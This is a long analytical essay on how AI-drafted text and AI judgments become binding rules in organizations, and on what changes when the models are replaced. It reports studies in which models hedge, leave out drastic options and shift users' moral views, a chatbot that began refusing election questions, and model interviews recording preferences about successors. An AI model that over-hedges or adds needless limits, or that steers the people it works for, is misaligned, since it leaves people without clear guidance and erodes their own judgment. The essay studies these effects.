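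Under federal guidance, an AI use counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects, for example on people's health. The label therefore depends partly on how much people rely on the output. The same tool's draft is a principal basis when a clinician signs it unread, but not when a clinician uses it as a reminder. VA couldn't measure either kind of use, so it is hard to see how it could know that the label didn't apply.

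VA's leaders had a reason for their light oversight, since federal policy told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice, that level was the individual clinician. This is defensible if clinicians have time to check every draft, but much less so if they use the tools because they are short of time.

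The inspector general's own team used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. Colleagues evaluated the team's standard prompts first, and the team later compared the output with the original material. This shows that shared prompts and their output can be checked, though a team writing one report has more time to do this than a busy clinic.

The first formal warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in January. VA responded by giving its patient safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the center now plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. In May, replying to a draft of the full review, VA set a target of April 2027 for guidance on permitted clinical uses, how to check them and the penalties for misuse. This guidance may make clinicians more careful with the model's drafts,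 but a policy that made them justify every change to a draft would make them less careful.

### AI-drafted employee handbooks

A model's draft probably becomes a binding rule more often through employee handbooks than through federal regulations, but there is less evidence about handbooks. *Considerations When Using AI to Draft and Review Employee Handbooks and Policies*, by the employment law firm Littler, reports that a growing number of vendors sell AI platforms for handbooks and policies, and that many human resources professionals use general-purpose AI tools to draft policies, revise old ones and answer questions about compliance. Littler is well placed to hear about this from employers, but it doesn't say how many professionals use the tools this way, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate.

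Once an employer adopts the text, employees have to follow it, even if they never consult a model or know that one was involved. If a handbook includes a model's suggestion that staff report sick by 8 a.m., an employee who calls at 8:20 could get a warning. The manager who gives it would be enforcing the handbook, not deferring to a model. As in Kingsland, the people who apply the rule may not know who wrote it.

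Somebody at the company has at least one chance to read a drafted handbook before it takes effect. The vendors' platforms could remove that chance, because the vendors promise automatic updates in real time. If an employer agreed in advance to accept every update, it would in effect be ordering staff to follow whatever the system wrote next. An employer can avoid this by approving each change, and some platforms may well require it.

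It isn't clear how often employers rewrite the handbook rules a model drafts for them, or how often managers ignore the published rules. Many handbooks contain rules that nobody enforces, whoever wrote them. A rule that managers never applied would have changed as little as the scores that Virginia's judges ignored. Researchers could compare saved drafts with the published handbook, and the handbook with disciplinary records. If a rule came from a model, survived editing and led to warnings, it would be a clear case of a model's judgment becoming binding.

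## How does a model's character get into an organization's rules?

An employer that adopts a model's rule about reporting sick gets one of many possible rules. A different model might have set a later deadline, or required managers to ask for the reason before giving a warning. Some of this variation is chance, since the same model can answer the same question differently twice. Differences between models that persist across many drafts come from the models' character.

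### How developers shape character

A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it further toward the behavior the company wants. Two large developers publish descriptions of that behavior. One is Anthropic, whose *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and conduct it intends for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank a model's possible responses. The current constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

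OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its earlier rules on style. A model trained under the new Spec will still have a style, but fewer published rules will explain it.

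These documents tell an organization how a developer wants its model to behave, which may differ from how the model does behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Office policies also involve many questions that neither document settles, such as how many days of sickness should require a doctor's note. The only way to find out how a model tends to answer them is to look at its answers.

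### Commitments that outlast their reasons

The American sociologist Philip Selznick argued that organizations can have a character too. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he distinguished an organization that is merely a tool, which its owners would happily replace with a better one, from an institution that people value for its own sake. An organization becomes an institution partly by making commitments. It hires a certain kind of person, relies on certain allies and gets used to certain methods. Each choice may have had a good reason at the time, but people later keep to it because they have built their work around it, even if the reason no longer applies.

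Selznick had seen this happen at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win local support, the agency ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. It got the support, but its allies pushed it away from some of its original policies, including public ownership of the land around its reservoirs.

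In Selznick's view, most administrative decisions are routine and don't affect an organization's character. The critical ones are about things like whom to recruit and whom to serve. So a model's suggestion about parking permits will probably never affect that character. But a clause that looks routine can become a commitment if a company goes on to hire, train and budget around it.

### One clause, two dispositions

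Suppose an electricity company asks for a policy clause on abusive callers. Both of the following drafts are invented. A model with a directive disposition might write:

> If a caller threatens or insults you, warn them once. If they continue, end the call. You do not need a supervisor's permission. Record the time and the reason.

A model with a more cautious, comforting disposition might write:

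> We recognize that difficult calls can be distressing. We encourage employees to stay calm, acknowledge the caller's frustration and, where appropriate, consider speaking to a supervisor about next steps.

The cautious draft omits the option of ending the call. Its warm, formal wording may set the tone for the company's other policies. It also hedges with "where appropriate", so a clerk with a shouting caller on the line can't tell what she is allowed to do. If the company later uses a model to grade recorded calls against the clause, a clerk who hangs up will probably lose points under the cautious version but not under the directive one.

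Neither clause is obviously better. The directive one might lead a clerk to hang up on a frightened customer whose power has been off for two days. If the company adopted the cautious clause, hired clerks for their patience, paid extra supervisors to take over bad calls and advertised that it never hangs up on anyone, it would have the kind of commitment Selznick described. That commitment might well survive a switch to a different model, even though the original reason for it may have been only a model's habit of phrasing.

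### Options that drafts leave out

Models sometimes recognize a problem but leave out the most drastic remedy. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community where people describe trouble with a partner and readers vote on the replies. The study compared each model's advice with the top-voted comment. In one post, a woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried talking openly about how his behavior made her feel.

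The main measure counts phrases about leaving ("break up", "walk away") and staying ("communicate", "forgive"), then calculates the share about leaving. That share was 58% for the community and between 20% and 40% for the models. The gap was widest where the community was surest. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used language about leaving, mostly cases of abuse, infidelity or danger, the share was 87% in the top comments and between 34% and 57% for the models.

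The models used terms like "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, so they had not simply failed to detect the danger. For the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, the share of their language about leaving was still only 39%, compared with 28% for posts that none of them classified that way.

Counting words is crude, because "communicate" counts toward staying even in "communicate that you are leaving". The models were also small and cheap, and stronger models may behave differently. Van Nuenen chose this community because it is unusually blunt, and doesn't treat its advice as correct. Its members hear one side of a story and can't check whether the person is able to leave. The study therefore shows that the models' advice differs from one group's norms, but doesn't show that it is worse. An organization with firm norms might see a similar difference. For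 example, a charity that tells people in danger to get out first and talk later could ask a model for a leaflet and get one that begins with talking.

### Wording and tone

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied tone with a game. Players act as a human resources officer at a fictional company and write emails about five awkward situations, such as telling a new engineer that he can't have a private office. The researchers collected more than 600 emails from people and models, and had another model score each one for empathy and formality.

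Most of the models' emails were formal and empathetic. The human emails varied much more, and some were curt or openly annoyed. When models rewrote the human emails, they moved them toward the same style, and the emails that started furthest from it changed the most.

If everyone in an office used a model to polish their emails, the office would probably end up with a house style that nobody had chosen. People who never use a model would then pick up that style from templates. Customers may well prefer it to a curt reply, but a Bellingham resident who complained about unplowed snow found ChatGPT's courteous answer dismissive.

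### Hedges and refusals

Hedging matters more in a rule than in a letter, because changing "must" to "may" turns a duty into a choice. Van Nuenen compared how often advice used words of obligation, such as "should" and "must", and words of possibility, such as "might" and "could". Words of obligation made up 40% of the combined total in the community's advice and 9% to 20% in the models'. The community also used about five phrases that permit or suggest an action ("you can leave") for every one that only offers sympathy or affirms what someone deserves. For the models, the ratio was roughly one to four.

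A hedged rule leaves the decision to someone else. If the clause on abusive callers says "where appropriate", a supervisor will have to decide what is appropriate, perhaps after the clerk has hung up. Power then moves to whoever interprets the rule, as it did in Weber's history of law. Sometimes a company should want this, because a model without information about the company's legal duties should leave room for the judgment of someone who has it.

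If a model declines to draft grounds for dismissal and suggests consulting a lawyer, a large firm will call its lawyer and may get a better rule. A small shop may go without a rule, so the owner will keep deciding each case personally.

### Grading other people's work

An organization can also use a model to judge what people write. In the email game, GPT-4o played the recipients and decided which emails achieved their goal. People's emails passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the two best models. Weaker models did about as well as people. Having a model rewrite a human email often helped, and in the private office scenario some of these combinations passed nearly every time.

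These figures show what GPT-4o rewards. A human engineer who wanted a private office might have reacted differently to the same emails. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if companies use models to screen applications or complaints, people will have a reason to write in the way those models reward.

They also found that larger and more capable models agreed with each other more about which emails passed. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often two judges disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

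alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the judges always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The most capable models reached about 0.5. If half of all verdicts were passes, two judges would disagree by chance on about half of the emails, so an alpha of 0.5 means they still disagreed on about a quarter. An applicant whom one model rejected would have a fair chance of passing with another.

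Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models are converging on shared norms that may differ from people's. The agreement is real, but better models may agree more only because they understand the situations better. For example, the new engineer's salary was rising from $150,000 to $200,000, and some emails cited the raise to head off further argument about the office. Smaller models liked this tactic, but larger ones didn't. The researchers themselves considered it tactless, so here the larger models were closer to the judgment of at least some people.

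Models can disagree much more sharply when they grade people. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared five models' ratings of 600 German loan applicants, half of whom were good risks according to historical records. GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of the applicants as good risks, and DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% as good risks. Yet both models matched the records about half the time, no better than chance. A bank that tested only accuracy would have found the two nearly equal, although DeepSeek-v3.2 would have turned away almost every applicant.

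### From one person's views to an institution's

A model might also influence rules by changing the moral views of the people who write them. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges an act by whether it breaks a moral rule, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its overall consequences.

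In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so deontology and utilitarianism conflict, while in the other half it would not, so the act is wrong under both. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma gives a separate score for each leaning.

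Participants moved toward the principle their model's arguments supported. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. If the scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 0.90 means the average member of the more deontological group scored higher on that measure than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

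Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay and a sign of deep internalization. That seems too strong, since the deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered an argument about one case without adopting the principle behind it. Still, an effect of that size after two weeks is hard to dismiss.

The second experiment tested whether the effect extended to real policy questions. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 new policies that a local government might introduce, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal prostitution. A control group had judged the dilemmas without a model. The deontological model made people lean more toward rules, and this shift was associated with less agreement with 10 of the policies and a lower likelihood of voting for each of the 11. The utilitarian model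 also shifted people's moral leanings, but that shift had no significant indirect effect on their views of any policy.

The policies that lost support included both new freedoms and new restrictions. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that someone who worries about breaking a moral rule may find it safer to leave things as they are. So a model's character might affect which rules an organization never adopts, as well as the wording of those it does. But the evidence about policies is indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a model but could not assign them a moral leaning. Something else about people who lean toward rules might explain their dislike of the policies.

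Ordinary office use is also much milder than the first experiment, in which participants averaged about 49 exchanges with a model built to argue for one theory. An employee who asks for help with a travel policy gets a few answers from a model that wasn't built to argue for a particular policy, though those answers accumulate over several years.

A small change in how individuals vote can cause a larger change in what a group decides. Suppose five managers decide by majority vote whether to adopt a strict attendance rule, and each is equally likely to vote for or against it. The rule passes half the time. If they all use a model that raises each manager's chance of voting yes to 60%, and they vote independently, the rule passes 68% of the time. If they used models that leaned in different directions, the effects could cancel out. The managers might also argue, or one of them might care enough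 about attendance to ignore the model.

That calculation is an inference, because the participants in these experiments were not making decisions for an institution. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can change individuals' moral judgments. Van Nuenen compared texts but didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice, and Nguyen and colleagues used an invented company. Researchers have rarely, if ever, traced a model's disposition into a rule that a real organization adopted and enforced.

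### Instructing, choosing and editing a model

A model's character arguably matters much less to an organization than these studies suggest, because the organization can tell the model what it wants. OpenAI intends organizations to do this. Newsroom America explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, while developers direct their applications and users direct the work within them. The electricity company could add "let clerks end abusive calls" to its request, and even the cautious model would probably include that rule.

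Weller and Barkett tested how well models adopt an institution's way of deciding, using 1,000 past decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They estimated how much weight the court had given to features of each case, such as long delays or problems with legal counsel, and did the same for the decisions of ten models. They compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and negative numbers mean an opposing pattern.

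Without guidance, the models' match with the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. The lowest and highest scores both came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so a model's maker is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular court. Price and performance on general benchmarks didn't predict the match either. The researchers then told the models which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak signs of a violation. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from slightly below zero to about 0.6. An organization that knows how it decides can therefore correct a badly matched model, at least sometimes, or test several models and choose a better one.

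The same approach mostly failed with the German loans, where no model got above 0.21. When told how the lender had weighed its applicants, the models gave more weight to the length of the loan and the state of the applicant's checking account, but not to sex and marital status or to being a foreign worker, both of which the lender had used. Training against discrimination may explain this, but the models were so poor at the task overall that Weller and Barkett could not be sure. If it does, the models' character overrode the organization's policy, which many people would welcome.

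Feedback can also make a model overcorrect. In a separate test, the researchers showed each model how its decisions differed from the lender's. Grok 4.1 Fast rated 37.5% of applicants as good risks before the feedback and 99.5% afterward.

Instructions about manner also have mixed results. When van Nuenen asked the four models to answer as members of the Reddit community would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%, but the gap in giving permission to act grew by 77%. The models sounded more like the community but became even more inclined to offer sympathy instead of permission. Examples may work better than descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues found that a version of Qwen 3 could not write cold, casual emails when they only asked for them, but came closer when they showed it human examples.

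A model's answers can change quickly after an organization puts it to use. On September 29, 2026, the day the US government launched its America.gov chatbot, the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments that found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. This contradicted President Trump, who had just unveiled the chatbot. When asked the same question a day later, it declined to comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

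It was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. If they had, the case would be strong evidence that organizations control their models, since officials would have replaced an answer with a refusal within a day. But the change was narrow, as the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever on the same day. An organization may correct the answers that embarrass it and leave the model's default behavior in place everywhere else. People also noticed the new answer because politicians had shared the old one. Few employees would notice a similar change in a tool that drafts their company's leave policies.

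Editing is the last chance to remove a model's habits from a draft, and editors catch unwanted wording more easily than omissions. An editor can easily cut "we recognize that difficult calls can be distressing", but must already know that clerks could hang up to notice that the draft never mentions it. Bellingham's staff mostly reworded the principles that seem to have come from ChatGPT and kept the substance, perhaps because they agreed with it.

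All these remedies work better for an organization that already has a position. The European Court of Human Rights had decades of decisions to compare with a model's. A twelve-person firm that asks a model for its first bullying policy has no past decisions to describe and no older policy to check the draft against, so the model's defaults are likely to have the most influence there.

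## What happens to the rules when the model is replaced?

The defaults a firm relies on may change, because developers replace models within months. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Claude Opus released by Anthropic between February and September 2026. Office rules often last for years. If a rule came from one version, or tells staff to consult "the model", staff will soon be following it while using a version that the rule's writers never tried.

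### Weber's six ways to settle a succession

The followers of a charismatic leader have a similar problem when the leader dies. Weber lists six ways to solve it, and each gives people a different reason to accept the successor.

| Way of choosing | Weber's example | Why people accept the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Search by criteria | The search for a child who is the new Dalai Lama | The child shows the expected signs |
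| Oracle or lot | Saul, whom a war oracle is said to have chosen | People trust the technique |
| Designation by the leader | Roman magistrates, and later dictators | The leader named the successor |
| Designation by the leader's staff | Bishops and kings whom clergy or nobles crowned | Qualified people identified the right person |
| Heredity | Hereditary monarchs | The successor belongs to the right family |
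| Ritual transfer to an office | Priests who receive their power by anointing | The rite passed on the power |

Models' authority in organizations is mostly not charismatic, so there is no reason to expect every row to have a counterpart. Only the search by criteria and heredity seem to have one.

An organization searches by criteria when it writes down what it needs from a model and tests each candidate before switching, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends. In that paper's small manual trial, one Claude version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. The search for a new Dalai Lama is meant to find the same person in a new body, but organizations mostly test models to find a more capable one. A model can pass every test of ability and still decide requests differently from its predecessor. Testing is more like the Dalai Lama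 search if the organization checks the new version against answers it accepted from the old one. Weber noted that a tradition grows up around such criteria, which in an office could make the first model's answers the standard for all later models.

Someone who trusted one version of Claude or GPT may trust the next because it has the same name. Weber observed a somewhat similar pattern in hereditary monarchies, where people recognize the heir's position rather than the heir's own qualities, which may be missing altogether. The parallel is plausible, but researchers have rarely, if ever, measured how much people trust a new model because of its name.

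In Weber's version of designation by the leader, the retiring model itself would have to name its successor, and users would have to accept the successor for that reason. A developer's choice of successor resembles this, but the company is recommending its next product. OpenAI's list of retiring models, for example, has a column for the recommended replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* comes closest to Weber's version. The company interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences about future models, but it doesn't commit to acting on them.

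When an organization's own staff pick the next model, they also only superficially resemble a leader's staff designating a successor. Weber insisted that the leader's staff had a duty to find the one person who truly had the gift. A majority could get it wrong, and a wrong choice required atonement. An IT department compares prices and features, and can switch models again the next year.

A policy of consulting "the approved model" creates something like a post, and whichever version fills it has the policy's backing. This is an ordinary office under legal-rational authority, like a tax inspector's, rather than charisma of office. No developer seems to choose models by lot, and nobody believes that a launch event gives a model its powers.

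### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Before the retirement date, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves.

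OpenAI also said that these users' feedback had shaped the personality of the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after removing GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgment that the new model was less capable. This is probably true of many users but not all. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work, for example in a creative business. Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed a bond. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they are weak evidence about users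 in general.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study, covering 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Wu concludes that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for the people who used it. That is convincing for the people who posted under the hashtag, but they are the people one would expect to miss GPT-4o.

Personal attachment differs from organizational dependence, and the #Keep4o posts are mainly evidence of attachment. An attached user wants one particular model and notices at once when it is gone. An organization depends on a model when its procedures stop working properly without one, even if nobody there likes it. It may accept any version whose output still fits its forms.

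There is less evidence of this kind of dependence. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI lets a workspace turn on some older models for a limited time if its workflows rely on them. OpenAI presumably offers this because some customers need it, but the page doesn't include a count. Organizations that needed the extra time may have turned on the setting without protesting in public.

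### How much warning organizations get

An organization that writes a model into its procedures needs to know how long that model will be available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared the published terms of five developers and one hosting company in October 2026. For their generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral stated a minimum of six months' notice before retirement and Anthropic stated 60 days, while Google stated no minimum for its stable versions. Facchini could check the notice actually given in two cases, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, and both companies gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

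Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. This would let it bring an old model back, but customers can't use a model while it is only in storage. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no such commitment for other models.

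Sometimes a provider changes the model behind a name. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing the older version. It announced this in a changelog, which few office workers are likely to read. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

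All nine developers in the study offer dated or numbered model versions to customers who connect their own software. But none of the seven that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering at a given time. An employee who uses one of those chatbots therefore can't record exactly which version gave the advice.

### Same question, different verdict

A new version of a model would have little effect on a rule if it made the same judgments as the old one. Guo tested this by having twenty models use the review form from ICLR, a machine learning conference, to review papers submitted there. The form has a rating scale of 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as favoring acceptance.

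Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% of a sample of about two dozen papers above the acceptance line. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed 12% above it. Fifteen papers dropped below the line and none rose above it. When Guo ran each version a second time, only one paper crossed the line, so chance explains very little of the gap. In a random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the same two versions. Two versions of Gemini differed by about as much. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation.

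Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 still largely agreed on which papers were better. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, but the share accepted fell by 44 points with the newer version. It had mainly become stricter about which papers to accept. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't bring either close to that rate, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

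An organization can't avoid such a change just by ignoring the model's rating and reading its comments. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had a third model, from OpenAI, rate the papers from the critiques alone. The share of papers it rated on the accept side was 35 percentage points lower when it read the newer version's critiques. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. People who read the longer list may well become stricter too, though Guo didn't test this.

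This doesn't show that the newer version was wrong. Human reviewers favored accepting the papers in 31% of their reviews, a rate between those of the two versions. Newer versions are also not always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each of five version changes altered how severely models scored essays, but the direction varied, even within one family of models.

A new model can also have the same bias as the old one but express it differently. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. Every model favored founders from elite universities. In September 2025, DeepSeek's model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. A fund that had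 learned to check for bias in the amounts would have thought it was shrinking.

A single version of a model can be quite consistent. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made the same decision 97% of the time when researchers gave it identical complaints again later. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models gave the same moral verdict at least 97.5% of the time when asked again two to four weeks later.

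But a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Facchini found a smaller change in a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 after a year. The overall pattern of its biases had shifted, but no single bias had clearly changed by the strictest test, and Facchini couldn't tell what had caused the shift.

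These studies measured models' outputs, not organizations' decisions. They covered tasks, such as grading and investing, in which a model has to choose a cutoff. Staff make the same kind of judgment under many office policies, such as when they decide who deserves an exception.

### One policy with two outcomes

Suppose a college gives emergency grants to its students. A staff member once asked a model whether a broken laptop counts as an emergency, and it answered that the college should pay up to $600. The college copied that answer into an invented policy with two clauses:

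> 1. Pay up to $600 to replace a student's broken laptop.
> 2. For any other request, consult the model and follow its recommendation.

The developer then replaces the model with a stricter version. Of the 100 other requests the college gets each year, the old version would have recommended paying 70, and the new one recommends paying 40. Thirty fewer students a year get a grant, although the second clause has not changed and nobody at the college decided to be stricter. The finance office may notice that spending has fallen, but it could easily conclude that students had fewer emergencies.

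The new version might reject the first clause, the laptop rule, perhaps because the college library now lends laptops. But staff don't ask it about laptops, because the clause already settles the question. A student with a broken laptop still gets $600, while a student who can't afford the bus to a hospital placement may get nothing. Staff probably don't know that they are applying two versions' standards at once.

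The copied clause isn't necessarily worse for being old. Students can read it before they apply, and it can't change overnight. The new version's disagreement is a reason to review the clause but doesn't show that it is wrong, since the new version may just be harsher. The second clause can take new facts into account, such as the library's laptops, if someone gives the model that information. But students can't know in advance what the model will recommend, and last year's grants are a poor guide.

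The college could name a particular version in the second clause. That would probably keep the recommendations steadier for a while, but the developer will eventually retire that version. Staff would then have a clause they can't follow, or the developer might redirect their requests to the successor under the old name, and staff might not notice the change.

The first clause could change too. If the college asks the new version to tidy up its handbook, the model may drop the laptop grant or add a condition to it. A manager who expects only style edits might approve the draft without realizing that the policy has changed.

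## What makes the arrangement hard to reverse?

The college could rewrite the clause in a few minutes, stop consulting the model, and let its staff judge the grant requests again. But it might not run the grants well, because the people who used to weigh such requests may have left, and the finance office may have planned its budget around the model's recommendations.

By studying technologies and political institutions, social scientists have developed a general theory of why early choices persist. There is less evidence about AI. The best evidence on lost skill concerns AI that reads medical images, and the two best-known withdrawals involved older, simpler calculations.

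### How early choices raise the cost of leaving

Path dependence means that early choices make alternatives harder to adopt later. The economist W. Brian Arthur published its best-known model in 1989. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier customers chose.

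Suppose that customers choose between two technologies, A and B. A customer's favorite is worth 10 points and the other 6, and each earlier customer adds 1 point to the technology they chose. If A has 12 customers and B has 7, a newcomer who prefers B gets 6 + 12 = 18 points from A and only 10 + 7 = 17 from B. That newcomer chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later. Arthur proved that one technology always gains such a lead eventually, but which one depends on the order in which customers happen to arrive.

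The political scientist Paul Pierson applied this idea to institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He takes four sources of this difficulty from Arthur, and all four could apply to the college. It has paid to set up the model, its staff have learned how to word requests, other offices have adjusted to the recommendations, and everyone expects the arrangement to last, so nobody prepares for anything else.

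Habit can also make an arrangement hard to reverse. In Zucker's experiment with the point of light, people kept to an arbitrary estimate even though they would have lost nothing by dropping it.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that avoidable mistakes should rarely last, because somebody can usually profit from a better option. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for markets but much less for politics, where competition is weak, leaders think only a few years ahead, and people often design rules to be hard to change. A parcel company whose model picks bad routes will lose customers to a rival, while a city that handles late fees badly will keep its water customers because they have no other supplier.

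An arrangement is locked in when it persists even though a better one is known or likely to exist. A rule that lasts because it works well is not locked in, however old it is.

### Lost skill

People who stop making a certain kind of judgment may get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's colon. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

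The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without the tool, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Before they had the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% on days with the tool and 22.4% on days without it. A manager who looked only at the later figures might conclude that removing the tool would harm patients, though the earlier figure suggests that the doctors had done no worse before they had it. If the tool did weaken their unaided work, that decline made the tool look more useful.

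But the tool may not have caused the drop. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, because Poland had suspended its screening program and they could take more patients from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they look for polyps. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

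*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

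The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If they are right, an organization that went back to human judgment might perform worse for a few months and then recover. The trial could have missed a modest lasting effect, though, because some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

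All these doctors also kept examining patients themselves. A grants officer who only approves a model's recommendations gets much less practice, and an officer who joined after the model arrived may have no earlier skill to recover.

### Lost staff

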